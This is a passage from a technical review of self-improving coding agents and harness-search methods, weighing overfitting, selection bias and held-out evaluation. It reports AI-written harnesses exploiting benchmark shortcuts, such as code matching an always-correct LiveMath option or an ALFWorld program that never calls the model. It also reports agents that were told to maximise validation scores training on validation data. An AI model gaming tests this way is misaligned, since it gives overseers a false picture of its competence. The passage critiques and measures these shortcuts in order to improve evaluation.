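Running the starting and final agents on the other 300 tasks would have given a much cleaner estimate. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of 60 tasks at about $350, so 300 tasks would cost about $1,750 per agent, perhaps more for the final agent because stronger agents tend to use more computation. The whole search cost about $22,000.

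### DGM's score on the rest of Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues did run this kind of check on Polyglot, where tasks cost far less. The best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 search tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. They report the full-benchmark result in their summary of the paper.

The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so even the 30.7% is partly a search score. Liu and colleagues confirm that Polyglot has 225 tasks. If the final agent solved the same number of search tasks when it ran the full benchmark, its score on the rest was

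(69 − 19) / (225 − 50) = 50/175 = 28.6%

| Polyglot tasks | Starting agent | Final agent | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 search tasks | 7 (14.0%) | 19 (38.0%) | 24.0 |
| All 225 tasks | 32 (14.2%) | 69 (30.7%) | 16.4 |
| Remaining 175 tasks (estimate) | 25 (14.3%) | 50 (28.6%) | 14.3 |

By this estimate, the agent doubled its score on the remaining tasks, but the gain was only about 60% as large as on the search tasks. The estimate depends somewhat on the assumption. If part of the 38.0% was luck and the agent solved only 16 of the search tasks the second time, its score on the remaining tasks was 30.3%.

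The remaining 175 tasks aren't all new either, because DGM first screens each agent on 10 tasks, and nine of them are among the 175. The tenth, the Python version of an exercise about dominoes, is among the 50, so the search used 59 different tasks and left 166 unused. An agent has to solve more than 40% of the screening tasks to reach the longer test, so the final agent must have solved at least four of the nine. If it got the same result each time it attempted a task, it solved between 41 and 46 of the 166 unused tasks, or about 25% to 28%.

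Selection bias could explain most of the drop. For an agent with a true accuracy of 28.6%, a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.4 points, and DGM picked the best of many agents. The starting agent, which the search did not select, scored about the same on the search tasks as on the others.

Zhang and colleagues also ran DGM on Polyglot three times and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The search therefore reliably reaches a similar score, but if these scores come from the search tasks, as the main 38.0% does, each run has the same upward bias.

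### What DGM's transfer tests exclude

Zhang and colleagues respond to the concern about overfitting with several transfer tests, running the finished agent unchanged under new conditions. The table shows the results in percent. The model in the first two rows is inferred from the starting scores.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
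| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The first row is the best evidence that DGM made a generally better coding agent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench had no access to Polyglot during the search, so its gain there can't come from fitting Polyglot's tasks or from lucky selection on them. The gain is nearly four standard errors, too large to be noise. Its score of 28.9% is also about what the agent evolved on Polyglot appears to reach on Polyglot tasks not used in its search, so evolving on Polyglot seems to have added little on new tasks from that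 benchmark.

This test doesn't measure how much of the rise to 50.0% on SWE-bench would remain on new SWE-bench tasks. An agent can have both a better editing tool, which helps everywhere, and habits that help mainly on Django. The two benchmarks are also similar in form, since each gives the agent a code repository and an instruction and checks the result with tests. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends DGM, points out that DGM's step for writing improvement instructions was designed for coding benchmarks, which limits self-improvement in other fields.

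Transfer in the other direction is less certain. The SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 24.5%, a gain of nine tasks out of 200, or about one standard error if the two scores are independent. The gain may be real, but it is weak evidence of transfer.

Testing the new harness with another model rules out the possibility that it only compensates for the quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new attempts also remove the luck of the original ones, and a rise of 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far too large to be chance. But the test reuses the same 200 tasks, and a harness tailored to Django issues could help any model that attempts them, so the test can't detect whether the harness is fitted to the validation tasks.

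On Polyglot, the gains almost disappeared when the model changed. Each of the two Claude models solved only about three more of the 225 tasks with the evolved harness, which could easily be noise. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as further evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but differences this small don't support that claim. The evolved harness may mainly have fixed something that o3-mini did badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored higher with the starting harness than o3-mini with the evolved one.

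In the last test, Zhang and colleagues ran DGM on only the Python tasks in Polyglot, then tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It performed about as well on them as the agent evolved on all languages, and much better than the starting agent, so the gains probably don't come from tricks specific to Python.

However, Polyglot repeats many exercises in different languages. "Wordy", for example, is a search task in Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Of the 59 tasks in DGM's search set, 28 also appear there in another language. A rule about how one of these exercises treats invalid input could therefore carry over from Python to Rust without being useful for other programs. The overlap also makes the 166 tasks outside the search less independent than they appear.

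### Successors that reuse the same tasks

DGM tests each working agent on a fixed block of tasks, whereas HGM runs one task at a time and favors agents that look promising. HGM chooses which agent to modify based on the combined record of each agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that HGM reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

Liu and colleagues compared HGM and MGM on the same two task subsets as the earlier work. Each method had 200 single-task runs for about 25 agents, an average of eight per agent. Few agents can have run all 60 tasks during the search, so part of the winner's reported score probably comes from runs that didn't influence its selection. This reduces selection bias compared with DGM but doesn't remove validation fit, because failures on those tasks still shaped the code.

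Reusing a subset makes systems easier to compare, but it also gives researchers another way to overfit. If they adjust a new search method until it does well on these 60 tasks, they are using the tasks for selection too, even if each run of the method follows the rules.

MGM scored 93.2% on the Polyglot subset used in its search and 93.3% on the full benchmark, which implies about 93% on the remaining tasks. DGM gained much more on its search tasks than on others, but MGM's result suggests that this gap isn't inevitable. MGM's starting agent had solved only half of the subset, so the search may have fixed a few defects that affected many tasks.

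After evolving agents on Polyglot, Liu and colleagues tested them on parts of two other benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger projects, and SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, search subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

HGM's agent gained 27 points on the search tasks but did not improve on average on the other two benchmarks. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had 60 tasks. If so, HGM's agent solved two fewer tasks on one benchmark and one more on the other, while MGM's agent solved six and eight more, respectively. The comparison includes only one evolved agent per method, so it can't establish that MGM generalizes better as a method, but it shows that a large gain on the search tasks need not carry over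 to other benchmarks at all.

HGM also has a more encouraging transfer result. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, an evolved agent running on GPT-5 reached 57.0% on SWE-bench Lite, matching the best human-designed agents. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are both subsets of the same 2,294 tasks, so a clean test has to exclude the tasks they share. Two random subsets of their sizes, 300 and 500, would share about 65 tasks. Even with shared tasks excluded, both subsets would still contain issues from the same projects.

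Other recent systems define the roles of their tasks more clearly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* calls the tasks that guide its search a "steering split" and selects the agent that solved the most of them, with ties going to the earliest. It also describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. *Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* uses a language model to rank changes and runs the benchmark only on the most promising ones. The search therefore has fewer noisy benchmark scores to choose from, but the paper's reported gain of over 11% still comes from a subset of SWE-bench Verified.

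### Meta-Harness with and without separate test tasks

Lee and colleagues evaluated Meta-Harness in three ways. For text classification, the search used examples from three datasets, and the final scores came from separate test sets. The selected harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets, a substantial gain of 7.7 points over the best human-designed harness, which averaged 40.9%. The highest accuracy during the search was 56.7%. If the selected harness achieved that score, its generalization gap was about 8 points.

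The harness also ran on nine datasets that the search had not used. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the same human-designed harness, so its lead fell from 7.7 points to 2.9. Some of its advantage may be specific to the three original datasets, although the nine new ones also had higher starting scores, which left less room for improvement.

In mathematics, the search used 250 competition problems, and the test used 200 from other collections. The evolved harness finds solved problems in a library and adds them to the prompt. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates of the test problems from this library so that the harness could not look up their answers. Average accuracy over five models rose by 4.7 points. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but one, GPT-OSS-20B, had been used to select the harness. Its gain of 3.0 points was below the average, so there is no sign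 that the harness suits it especially well. A standard keyword search raised accuracy by 3.4 points, so only 1.3 points of the gain are clearly due to the evolved design.

Lee and colleagues used the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks for both search and test. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness scored 76.4% and the harness it started from scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. Lee and colleagues defend reusing the tasks by treating the benchmark as a discovery problem, where the aim is to find a harness that does well on these particular tasks. They also argue that the benchmark is so small and expensive that splitting it would weaken the search.

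The discovery argument works for FunSearch's cap sets because the user wants the particular set that the search finds. Few people need an agent for exactly these 89 tasks, so the score matters mainly as evidence of how the agent would do on other terminal work. The tasks used to search for the agent are poorly suited to providing that evidence.

The argument about size is stronger. In an experiment that illustrates it, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave AHE 45 training tasks, used 10 for validation and kept 34 for the test. Average test accuracy for three models was 63.2% before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

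They conclude that AHE seems prone to severe overfitting, but their experiment shows something more modest. It found no sign of a general improvement, and it could easily have missed one of several points. When they used all 89 tasks for both the search and the final score, average single-attempt accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, a single attempt changes the score by about 1.5 points. Ten validation tasks are also too few to tell similar harnesses apart.

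### VERSE's later test tasks

Wang and colleagues evaluated VERSE using separate tasks to select an agent and to report its score, a separation that many earlier experiments lacked. They could use larger task sets because SWE-rebench adds new GitHub issues every month.

| Set | Tasks | When SWE-rebench released them | What reaches the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 110 | January 2025 to February 2026 | Full traces |
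| Validation | 50 | January 2025 to February 2026 | A short summary of results |
| Test | 108 | March 2026 | Nothing |
| Newer test | 107 | July 2026 | Nothing |

The first three sets contain only Python projects. The newer test covers Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, and only 20 of its tasks are in Python.

The validation summary contains scores and lists of fixed and broken tasks, but no task text or traces. Wang and colleagues include it because the editor has read every training trace and so can't judge from training accuracy whether its changes generalize. This feedback can inflate validation accuracy, so the scores they report come from the two later sets.

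VERSE's best harness reached 42.3% on the March tasks and 37.7% on the July tasks, compared with 39.2% and 29.3% for the strongest existing optimizers. The lead is about nine tasks on the July set but only about three on the March set, where it could be chance given how much repeated runs of the same method varied. VERSE's figures are slightly optimistic because they are the highest test scores among four versions, one for each optimizer it extends. The strongest existing optimizer was also selected by test score, which makes the comparison fairer.

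The initial harness scored 34.0% on the March tasks, so VERSE added about 8 points on issues that its editor had never seen. Harness search can therefore produce gains on new tasks, even though the AHE experiment on Terminal-Bench found none. VERSE had more than twice as many training tasks and five times as many validation tasks as the AHE experiment.

The validation set also helped Wang and colleagues choose when to stop. In 15 of 18 runs, the harness with the best validation score matched the last round's harness on the test tasks or beat it by up to 6.8 points. In the other three, it scored at most 1.6 points lower.

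### What random splits miss

A random split assigns each task to a set by chance. This makes the sets similar on average, but it also puts closely related tasks in different sets. If the billing program from the opening example has five bug reports in a benchmark, the editor could read one during the search and write "In billing programs, read dates day first". Two of the other reports might end up in the test set, where the same rule would fix them and the fixes would count as success on new tasks.

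Such overlap is hard to avoid. Suppose a project supplies g tasks and each task goes into the test set with probability f. The chance that a given test task has at least one relative from the same project in the search is

1 − f^(g − 1)

With five tasks per project and half of all tasks in the test set, this is 94%.

A split by repository puts all of a project's tasks on the same side. It shows whether the agent has learned rules that work only for a few projects, such as Django's way of running tests. A good result does not rule out habits that suit Python projects in general. Close copies of a project, or two projects built on the same framework, can also end up on opposite sides unless the researchers group them together.

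VERSE splits tasks by date, using older ones for the search and newer ones for the test. This resembles real use, because a developer who deploys an agent today will apply it to future bugs. But a project can have issues from both February and March, so project-specific rules learned in the search can still help on the test. The 87 July tasks in other languages provide a stricter test, since the editor had learned only from Python projects. Later tasks protect against pretraining contamination only if they are newer than the model's training data, not just newer than the search tasks.

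For questions and documents, the corresponding unit is the topic or source, as in the experiment with cited reports. In Polyglot, the natural unit is the exercise, with all its language versions kept together. The choice of unit depends on the claim. A company that wants an agent for its own code may accept rules specific to its repositories and needs only a split by date, while a claim about programming in general also requires new projects.

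Keeping groups together has a cost, because related tasks provide less independent evidence. For a test with n tasks in groups of g, the effective number of independent tasks is roughly

n / (1 + (g − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between results within a group. With 100 tasks from 10 projects and r = 0.1, this is about 53. A random split of the same tasks doesn't avoid the problem if the claim is about new projects. It only makes the usual standard error, calculated as if there were 100 independent tasks, look more precise than it is.

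## Shortcuts and extra computation that a held-out test does not expose

Even a split that keeps related tasks together can't show whether a harness depends on something that every task in the benchmark shares. Suppose one script generated all the benchmark's billing programs and always wrote dates day first. A harness that assumes this order would read dates correctly in every billing task in the test set, but it would misread dates from a customer's program that writes the month first.

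*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark-wide shortcuts from those that recognize a particular task. Its example of a benchmark-wide shortcut comes from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. When a document states its units, such as "in thousands of dollars", a table begins on the next line 95.2% of the time. An editor that reads traces can notice this and have the solver look for units just above each table. Looking there also helps on held-out questions, because they use the same documents.

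A held-out gain can also come from extra computation. A harness that attempts each task five times and takes a majority vote will often beat one that tries once, on both old and new tasks. The gain is real, but the original harness might have done as well with five attempts.

### An option that is always correct

LiveMathematicianBench, or LiveMath, has multiple-choice questions about theorems from recent mathematics papers. To stop models from simply checking each option in turn, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in some questions with a statement that one of the others is correct "but a stronger result can be proven". The solver then has to find the valid statement and work out whether it can be strengthened. But the new option always replaces the correct answer, so it is correct wherever it appears.

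Ding and colleagues found this option in 21 of their 35 search questions and 53 of their 124 test questions. (They cite a different benchmark for the name LiveMath, but the wording of the option matches this one.) Without doing any mathematics, a harness that picks this option whenever it appears and otherwise guesses among five options would average 68% on the search questions, (21 + 14/5)/35, and 54% on the test questions, (53 + 71/5)/124.

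Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE all found the shortcut. For the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, Meta-Harness wrote code that searches the options for the phrase and returns the match without calling the model. The harness got all 53 of those test questions right, but only 22 of the other 71. SkillOpt's skill made the option the solver's "working default", and AHE added a section about it to the prompt. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) prints a skill that describes the option as the "canonical correct choice in many prompts".

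### Splitting a gain into three parts

Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), the method that Ding and colleagues developed, compares the original and evolved harnesses with two further versions. The *scaled* original gets as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses. If the evolved harness makes ten times as many model calls, for example, the original might get ten attempts and a majority vote. The *neutralized* harness is a copy of the evolved one with its detected shortcuts disabled and everything else unchanged. With S for the score on the search tasks, the three parts of the gain are

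T = S(scaled original) − S(original)

O = S(evolved) − S(neutralized)

G = S(neutralized) − S(scaled original)

T is the gain from extra computation, O is the gain from overfitting, and G is the remainder. They add up to the total gain, S(evolved) − S(original).

In one result, Meta-Harness raised the score of Qwen3-4B on SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 points, or 13 of 48 search tasks. The new harness warned the solver when a command had failed to change any file, which is useful in any project. It also warned the solver to trim its patch if the patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. The editor took these limits from the search traces. Disabling the patch-size warning lowered the score by 3 tasks, so O was 3/13, or 23%.

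The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls. To match this, Ding and colleagues gave the original harness three attempts per task instead of two. It solved 3 more tasks, so T was also 23%. The remaining 7 tasks made up 54%.

A held-out test would probably not expose the patch-size rule. Ding and colleagues kept only tasks that take up to an hour to resolve, so small patches are probably typical of the test tasks too.

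### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of optimizer, benchmark and solver, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. The averages for each benchmark, calculated from the published rows, are very different:

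| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 results come from ALFWorld and LiveMath, and overfitting averages only 3% in the other eight.

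The most extreme case is from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. Qwen3.5-0.8B solved none of the 50 search games with the original harness. The harness from Meta-Harness solved all of them without ever calling the model. Its 503 lines of code match the task against fixed templates, look up where each of 47 objects is likely to be, and choose every action by rule.

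This program also solved 93.3% of 120 test games, although 75 of them belonged to task types missing from the search set. For example, the code sends objects that need cooling to the fridge, even though no search game involved cooling. Ding and colleagues suspect that the editor, Claude Opus 4.8, had learned about this well-known benchmark during training. If so, the held-out score mostly measures what the editor had already learned and provides no information about the solver.

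CREATE rewards a large pool of valid and varied answers, so extra calls are an easy way to raise the score. Meta-Harness wrote a harness that makes 20 calls per question. When the original harness was scaled up to make more calls, it recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat the evolved harness for Qwen3.6-35B. SkillOpt can't add calls because it edits only the skill, and it achieved no significant gain on CREATE.

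The gains on SWE-bench look more like better harness design. Qwen3-30B gained 33.3 points, and HDA attributed 94% of that gain to the remainder. The main change was a general guard against badly formatted actions. Two other solvers gained four and six tasks, with 100% attributed to the remainder, but they did worse on the test tasks than with the original harness. HDA has no term for luck, so when it finds no shortcuts or extra computation, any selection bias counts toward the remainder. The significance test doesn't correct for this bias if it treats the winning harness as one chosen in advance.

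### What validation scores did and did not fix

Ding and colleagues also tested a common safeguard. In the 16 Meta-Harness searches, they gave the editor each candidate's overall validation score but no validation traces. They then ran the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score on the test tasks.

Choosing by validation score raised the average test result by 8.5 points on SWE-bench and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath. It helped in 10 searches and hurt in 6. The small effect on LiveMath is unsurprising because the validation questions contain the same option, so the same shortcut works on them. Validation can filter out rules only if they fail on benchmark tasks that weren't used in the search.

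In 14 of the 16 searches, the harness chosen by validation still had a test gain below the best search gain. Selection bias alone would make the best search gain too high, so this gap is weaker evidence of overfitting than it appears.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

In HDA, an AI agent follows a written procedure to look for shortcuts in the code, prompts and traces. A person then reviews how it plans to disable them and how it matches the computation. Ding and colleagues call O a lower bound on overfitting, because the agent can miss a shortcut or be unable to separate it from the rest of the harness. That holds only if the agent disables nothing but shortcuts, since disabling a useful rule would make O too high. They don't report how often two separate reviews of a harness would agree.

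They also cap the percentages. O can't exceed 100%, T can't exceed what O leaves, and G is the rest. Suppose a harness gains 10 points, disabling its shortcuts lowers its score by 9, and scaling the original adds 4. Without caps, O, T and G would be 90%, 40% and −30%, but the table would show 90%, 10% and 0%. Capping hides cases where the search did worse than extra computation alone, such as Qwen3.6-35B on CREATE, and understates T when O is large. Rounding can instead overstate T, since on CREATE the scaled original got three calls to match an AHE harness that averaged 2.46.

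### Overfitting or competence?

Deciding what counts as a shortcut is harder. Ding and colleagues count a rule as overfitting if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark or search set. One of their examples from ALFWorld is heating food in the microwave, which also works in most kitchens. The program that never calls a model is an excellent result for someone who only needs an agent for ALFWorld.

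*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) interprets the LiveMath gains differently, arguing that its scores "measure generalization" because the test questions are separate. One accepted edit raised GPT-5.5 from 37.6% to 66.9% on LiveMath, and SkillOpt raised Qwen3.5-4B from 22.4% to 52.0%. The paper presents the preference for "a justified stronger-result option" as procedural knowledge. But Qwen's score is close to the 54% that a solver could get by picking that option and guessing the rest. Yang and colleagues also moved LiveMath skills to two smaller models, which gained 4.5 and 5.6 points, but the questions stayed the same, so this test can't show whether the gains reflect generalization or a shortcut.

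The rule could still contain some real advice, because models tend to avoid the option. In the LiveMathematicianBench evaluation designed to resist answer checking, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 43.5% to 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Under AHE's prompt, the solver should choose the option if a stronger true statement exists, which is what the option means, yet HDA attributes all of AHE's gain to overfitting. Adding the option to some questions as a wrong answer would help settle whether that is right. Code that searches for the phrase would fail on those questions, unlike a solver that compares the strength of the statements.

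Zhu and colleagues judge what a harness learns by whether the task requires it. A harness may learn to keep track of units, because the questions can't be answered without them, but it shouldn't depend on where this release of the benchmark prints them. To test for such dependence, they keep the tasks and answers the same, change details such as the file layout or output format, and measure how much of the harness's gain over its original version disappears.

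On a synthetic benchmark with planted shortcuts, an optimizer called HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the original harness on held-out tasks. After Zhu and colleagues removed the shortcuts, its gain fell to 3.0 points, a drop of 8.7 points (95% interval 2.4 to 14.9). On SWE-Bench Pro, reformatting the issues and reordering the tool output cut HarnessEvolve's gain from 8.57 to 3.81 points. This second drop is much less certain because it amounts to five of 105 attempts on 21 tasks.

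Reading the harness isn't always enough to classify a rule. In one OfficeQA search, the editor told the solver to "keep an explicit unit for every operand". Zhu and colleagues consider this rule legitimate. But when they changed the format of the search results, a gain of 8.2 points on 49 questions became a loss of 5.1.

A different benchmark provides a stricter test. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, ran Meta-Harness on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and tested the result on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The score improved on the first and fell from 73.2% to 69.0% on the second. If the original harness has success rate p, and the new one fixes a share r of its failures and breaks a share q of its successes, the change in the score is

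(1 − p)r − pq

Here p was 0.732, r about 0.47 and q about 0.23. The new harness fixed nearly half of the failures, but it also broke some of the successes, and there were almost three times as many successes as failures. It would have broken even if q had been about 0.17. The net loss was under five of 113 tasks, so it may be partly noise.

Gains can carry over between benchmarks, however. Xia and colleagues' optimizer, TransHarness, adds checks that respond to events during a task. It learned only from SWE-Bench Pro tasks, yet it raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 main comparisons on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The harnesses being compared had the same execution limits, but they may still have used different amounts of computation.

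### More attempts instead of a new harness

HDA matches the computation that a finished harness uses on each task, but doesn't count the computation used to find that harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, by Wang and colleagues (not the VERSE group), includes the attempts made during the search. Five rounds of AHE with one attempt per task require as many attempts as trying every task five times with the original harness. The paper compares these two methods with two others that use the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, averaging over three models and two runs. In some experiments, the methods could use each task's tests.

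| Use of the budget | Without tests: final answer correct | With tests: solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

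Without tests, each of the three models chose the best of its own five independent attempts, and all three improved. AHE had no scores for choosing a harness, so it used its last one, which did slightly worse than the original on average. With tests, AHE solved more tasks than a single attempt but fewer than five independent attempts. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't give AHE an advantage either.

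Methods that make repeated attempts have an advantage in the right-hand column, because the tests identify a correct attempt. An agent in real use usually has no such tests. Repeated attempts also add the same cost for every new task, while a harness can be reused after a single search. For a company with thousands of future tasks, a modest improvement could repay the cost of that search. The comparison therefore shows that evolving a harness is a poor way to solve these 89 tasks, but the evidence against its value on new tasks comes from the separate experiment in which AHE's average test score did not change.

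Wang and colleagues also disabled the part of AHE that looks for existing harnesses tuned to the benchmark. This isolates what the loop learns from feedback, but the results don't measure the complete system's performance.

They suggest that Terminal-Bench may be a poor benchmark for finding harness improvements. Models already solve most of its tasks with a shell and a basic prompt, and they may be unable to solve the rest in any harness. A more informative test would use tasks that leave plenty of room for improvement, depend strongly on the harness and give detailed feedback. It would also compare the search with simpler uses of the same budget and, if the harness is meant for reuse, score it on separate tasks.

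Games met the first three conditions. Wang and colleagues let an agent rewrite its harness as it played the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to discover the rules by playing. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote tools that compare symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions, whereas it completed one level in 1,415 actions when it could only write notes.

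Each harness served a single game, so these gains don't show that the changes would help in another. The budget also counted only game actions, so the agent could spend extra computation on writing and running tools. On five games from EdgeBench, both methods had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. Rewriting the harness raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4, and gave better results in 7 of the 10 comparisons.

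## Giving the editor less to read

Many of the shortcuts in the last section began when an editor noticed a pattern in the tasks, such as an answer choice that was always correct. An editor that never sees the selection tasks is less likely to find such patterns or to tailor the harness to individual tasks. But the editor still needs some information about how its changes performed. The table lists four ways to provide it, roughly from strictest to loosest.

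| Feedback on the selection tasks | Example | What the editor learns |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per submission | The ladder of Bertran and colleagues | Whether the new version is the best so far |
| One overall score | HarnessOpt-Bench | How much better or worse it is |
| Pass or fail for each task, under an opaque identifier | VHarness-SRSI | Which results changed and, from usage counts, how the solver behaved |
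| A summary without task text | VERSE | Which tasks the last edit fixed or broke, and some error messages |

A complete pass/fail list for 50 tasks can carry 50 times as much information as a single bit and about nine times as much as a score, so the worst-case limits on overfitting differ greatly among the three.

### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents (Claude Opus running in Claude Code) machine learning problems to work on. An agent edits a training script, trains a model on the training data and submits it. A *ladder mechanism*, adapted from Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, then decides what the agent hears back:

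1. A separate program scores the model on validation data that the agent can't open.
2. If the score is the best so far, the program makes this model the champion and replies "improved".
3. Otherwise, it keeps the old champion and replies "not improved".
4. The run ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements, whichever comes first.

Blum and Hardt's version released a rounded score, whereas this one releases only the bit.

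The eight datasets covered census records, gene expression, sentence sentiment, two kinds of image classification, image generation, human preferences and language modeling. On held-out data from all eight, agents that received only the bit did as well as agents that received exact scores, or slightly better. Each version had three runs per dataset. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough for "better" or "not better" to guide the choice.

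The ladder also provides a usable guarantee. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the jth champion depends only on which of the other 49 submissions brought the remaining j − 1 improvements. There are at most N = C(49, j − 1) ways this could happen. With 95% confidence for all seven champions together, the validation score of the jth is within

√[ln(280N) / (2n)]

of its true accuracy, where n is the number of validation examples and 280 is 2 × 7/0.05. With 5,000 examples, the margin grows from 2.4 points for the first champion to 4.7 for the seventh, which could have come from any of about 14 million histories. A sharper inequality for classification tasks gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the measured gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. If the intervals of two champions don't overlap, the later one is better and not just luckier.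 The guarantee requires the researchers to fix both limits on the run in advance.

### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

A second experiment restricted the output of the search instead of its input. The agents saw exact validation scores and worked for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent then read their notes and code and described the strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent received only this prompt and the training data, and wrote its own training script. Anything the search agents had learned about the validation data could reach the fresh agent only through the prompt.

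The prompts read like shorthand. One 64-token prompt for language modeling begins "12L 768 6h128", which specifies a network with 12 layers and a width of 768. Fresh agents that received no strategy did only about as well as the first attempt of the original search, so the prompts carried useful information. Bertran and colleagues also shortened the language modeling prompt step by step. Cutting it to 16 tokens did not hurt the results, but at 8 tokens they became much worse because the batch size and two other settings no longer fit.

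With 32 tokens, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original validation result, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 improved versions they tried to rebuild. All three misses were in image classification. The 5% allowance is fairly lenient. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, where agents reached about 94% accuracy, a rebuilt model with 89.3% accuracy would pass despite making nearly 80% more errors than the original.

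A strategy that fits into so few tokens can't contain much detail about thousands of validation examples. Strictly, the resulting bound applies only to the fresh agent's model, but its close agreement with the original model suggests that the original didn't depend on such details either.

### Overfitting on purpose

If the short prompts carry only general strategy, gains from overfitting should disappear when a fresh agent rebuilds the result. To test this, Bertran and colleagues used the runs described earlier, in which agents had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximize performance on it. On some datasets, the researchers also made overfitting easier, for example by cutting CIFAR-10's validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabeling 10% of the images. The agents responded by training on the validation data.

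A version counted as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10% better than its held-out result. The test flagged a version if a fresh agent with a 128-token prompt got a result more than 5% worse than the version's validation result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

The test therefore had a sensitivity of 100% (38 of 38) and a specificity of 91% (58 of 64).

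The perfect sensitivity is partly due to how blatant the overfitting was. A model trained on 200 validation images gets its advantage from the images themselves, which don't fit into 128 tokens and which the fresh agent didn't have. Overfitting in a harness can be much easier to describe. "In billing programs, read dates day first" takes about ten tokens, and a fresh editor that received this line would reproduce the whole gain on the invoice task, so the test would not detect the overfitting.

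### From 5,000 examples to 50 tasks

Restricted feedback is less reliable on agent benchmarks because they have fewer examples. Apart from the language-modeling text, the main experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples. Suppose a new version is truly 2 points better than the champion, both solve about half of the examples, and their errors are independent. The reply will be "improved" about 98% of the time with 5,000 examples, but only about 54% of the time with 50 tasks. The guarantee is also weaker with 50 tasks, since the same formula gives a margin of 24 points for the first champion and 47 for the seventh.

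The agents could also read the training data and watch every training run, so they needed the validation bit only to check whether a change had helped. Training then put most of the information into the model. A harness, by contrast, contains only what the editor writes, so an editor with no traces and no training tasks has to guess what the solver needs.

Claude probably also knew a lot about some of these problems already, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are among the most studied datasets in machine learning and good settings for them are widely known. An editor working on a company's private billing software would have less prior knowledge. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had memorized validation data in pretraining could get around both restrictions. They consider this unlikely to explain their results, because the agents improved over many rounds instead of starting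 with their best model.

### A pass rate from a frozen holdout

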